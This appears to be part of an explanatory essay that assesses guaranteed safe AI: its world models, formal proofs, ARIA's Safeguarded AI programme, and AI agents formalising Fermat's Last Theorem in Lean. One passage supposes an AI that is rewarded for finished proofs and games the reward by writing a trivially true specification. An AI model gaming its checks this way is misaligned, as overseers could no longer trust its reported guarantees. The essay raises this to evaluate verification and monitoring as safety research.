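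**What would count as failure?** An overflow during ordinary rain would show that the tank's guarantee was wrong. Failure of the whole approach is harder to identify. The definition accepts a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. This makes it easier to build something but also lets supporters count a modest result as a success.

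**Partial instances.** HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, put formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on real vehicles. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add. Researchers automatically turned its method into ordinary code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. These are real guarantees, but they concern software, whose rules people know completely. The addition proof also covers only the extracted code, not the network it came from.

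The world model is the hardest missing ingredient to supply. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. He argues that even with such rules, a verifier would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

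People are harder still to model. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's reply to such objections, asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several world models at once and including more possibilities than can really occur, as the tank's model does. This works only up to a point, because a model that included everything people might do would probably include harm after almost any conversation, and the verifier could then approve very few conversations.

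Researchers are working on these gaps, though none of the work described here amounts to a model of human psychology. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can also analyse formally. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists at least 11 active projects on the underlying theory in *Funded projects*, including work on specification languages and on proofs about systems that contain neural networks.

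One way to judge a new proposal is to look at attempts to prove it impossible. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can meet strict definitions of safety, trust and general intelligence at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume is safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability.

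A variation on the halting problem shows how safety and trust can conflict with an AI's ability to answer every question a person can. Let E be a program that asks the AI whether E will stop. If the AI answers yes, E runs forever, and if it answers no or declines to answer, E stops. A safe AI, which never makes false claims, has to decline because either answer would be false. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can predict this and so knows that E stops, even though the AI can't safely say so.

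Having to decline one contrived question rules out very little in practice. An AI with that limitation could still be better than people at everything else, and guaranteed safe AI doesn't require the system to answer every question.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes a proof that even simplified kinds of self-checking are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Steve Omohundro had already answered a similar objection in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that designers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can choose ones that are easy to verify. The team behind seL4 did this with a small kernel. His argument is weaker for large neural networks, which developers train for performance rather than ease of proof.

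One way to judge a new proposal is to ask whether a weaker version would still be useful. For guaranteed safe AI, that version is using AI to write verified software, an idea even the critics like. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports it but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed most of the plan as too immature to matter if powerful AI arrives soon, but thought the part about software security was worth saving. Verified software would make break-ins harder even if nobody ever built a guaranteed safe AI, but it wouldn't stop an AI from giving harmful advice.

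### The British programme

ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed and Nora Ammann now directs. The programme's 2024 plan was to have AI manage things such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification.

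The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the final selection for an £18 million machine-learning project because he expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

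ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time.

ARIA's first funding call for the cybersecurity work was open until 1 July 2026. A later version of its *Safeguarded AI* invites more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the first call, so there were no results to judge.

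ARIA deserves credit for admitting that one of its starting assumptions had failed. But its applied work has moved away from physical systems, which would test the harder claim, and towards software, where the method already worked. The case for guaranteeing a general AI's behaviour is therefore not much stronger than it was in 2024.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, a natural time to review it. Reviewers could ask whether any team has a guarantee about a physical system that held when outsiders attacked both its assumptions and its code. If no team does, that would justify funding more verified software, but not a large programme to guarantee the behaviour of general AI.

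### Do cheap proofs solve the problem?

AI has made one of the three components much easier to get. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

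The first attempts went badly because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which others. They also had a human proof to follow. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, they worked from a 1995 account of the original argument, while Buzzard had been formalising a more modern one.

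Readers can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines if they trust Lean, its three standard axioms and the statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Before these results, Omohundro commented that he expected AI to reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026. That forecast has held up well, but he also expected this ability to "open the floodgates" for safety applications, which hasn't happened yet.

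Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case in an important way, because everyone already agreed on what to prove, which was that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. There is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to harm nobody.

A better prover doesn't improve the world model either. An AI could quickly prove that the tank never holds more than 90 litres, but the proof would depend on an assumption about rainfall that Lean can't check. Mistakes in the model can also make proofs worthless. If the model includes contradictory assumptions, such as that inflow never exceeds 10 litres and that it sometimes reaches 12, a correct checker will accept a proof of anything, including that the tank is always empty.

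An AI rewarded for finished proofs could also cheat by changing what it has to prove. Dalrymple points out in the ARIA interview that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But if the AI can also write the specification, it could prove that a 100-litre tank never holds more than 1,000 litres, which is true even when the tank is overflowing. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the ARIA programme aims to help people examine them.

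Run-time monitoring can deal with some of the remaining risk. A gauge on the tank could set off an alarm when inflow goes above 10 litres, warning the owner that the guarantee no longer applies. This is useful even with a proof, because the proof is about a model and the real tank may not match it. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, overlooked this in calling monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

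Using AI to find proofs quickly may help most with judging new ideas. An AI system could look for a utility function that meets all five requirements of the shutdown problem, or for a proof that none exists, and it might finish in days. It couldn't do the same for coherent extrapolated volition, because nobody has stated precisely enough what to look for. Proposals with exact definitions will therefore become much quicker to judge, while conceptual ones may stay as hard to judge as they are now.

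### Is there time for slow ideas?

Homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs each took about three decades to become usable. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a safety design that takes that long will be too late.

The main argument for near-term work is that it produces results quickly, so researchers can drop what doesn't work. Dalrymple gave this reason for moving towards cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* covers research that people can do today and that could help developers make future systems safe. Many of its suggestions are experiments on existing models, such as having one model monitor another or checking whether a model's written reasoning matches how it really reached its answer.

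The argument for funding a portfolio of ideas is that nobody knows which one will work or how much time is left. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the approaches within guaranteed safe AI as complementary, and the ARIA programme still pays for long-term theory alongside its applied projects. If a funder supports 20 speculative ideas, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If half of the successes would come too late, the chance that at least one succeeds in time is 40%.

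Those figures are too optimistic if the ideas depend on the same thing. Twenty designs that all need an accurate model of human behaviour could easily fail together. A good portfolio therefore needs many ideas with different missing ingredients.

AI could also shorten the wait, but how much depends on what is causing it. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was slow because experts had to spell out every step, and AI removed most of that work. AI might also have found a homomorphic encryption scheme sooner. It would have helped less with quantum computers, because people have to build and test the hardware, and it couldn't easily have created a market for private digital money in 1990. On a short schedule, a design that needs a proof or an algorithm is a better choice than one that needs new machines, customers or an international agreement.

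If AI will soon do research faster than people, it may make sense to postpone some speculative work until then. ARIA made a similar choice when it cancelled its machine-learning project. Carlsmith wants to automate the kinds of alignment research that experiments can check, then use the results to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He warns that this could fail if developers give it too little time, money or computing power, so he also wants them to be able to hold back AI's capabilities.

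Waiting could also leave later AI systems with less to learn from. AI systems learn partly from examples and expert feedback, and Carlsmith notes that alignment is short of both. Researchers who write precise definitions and record why old proposals failed could give later systems better material, even if their designs never succeed. That is a reason to fund some slow ideas now, but mostly with small grants and on the condition that each produces something others can check within a year or two.
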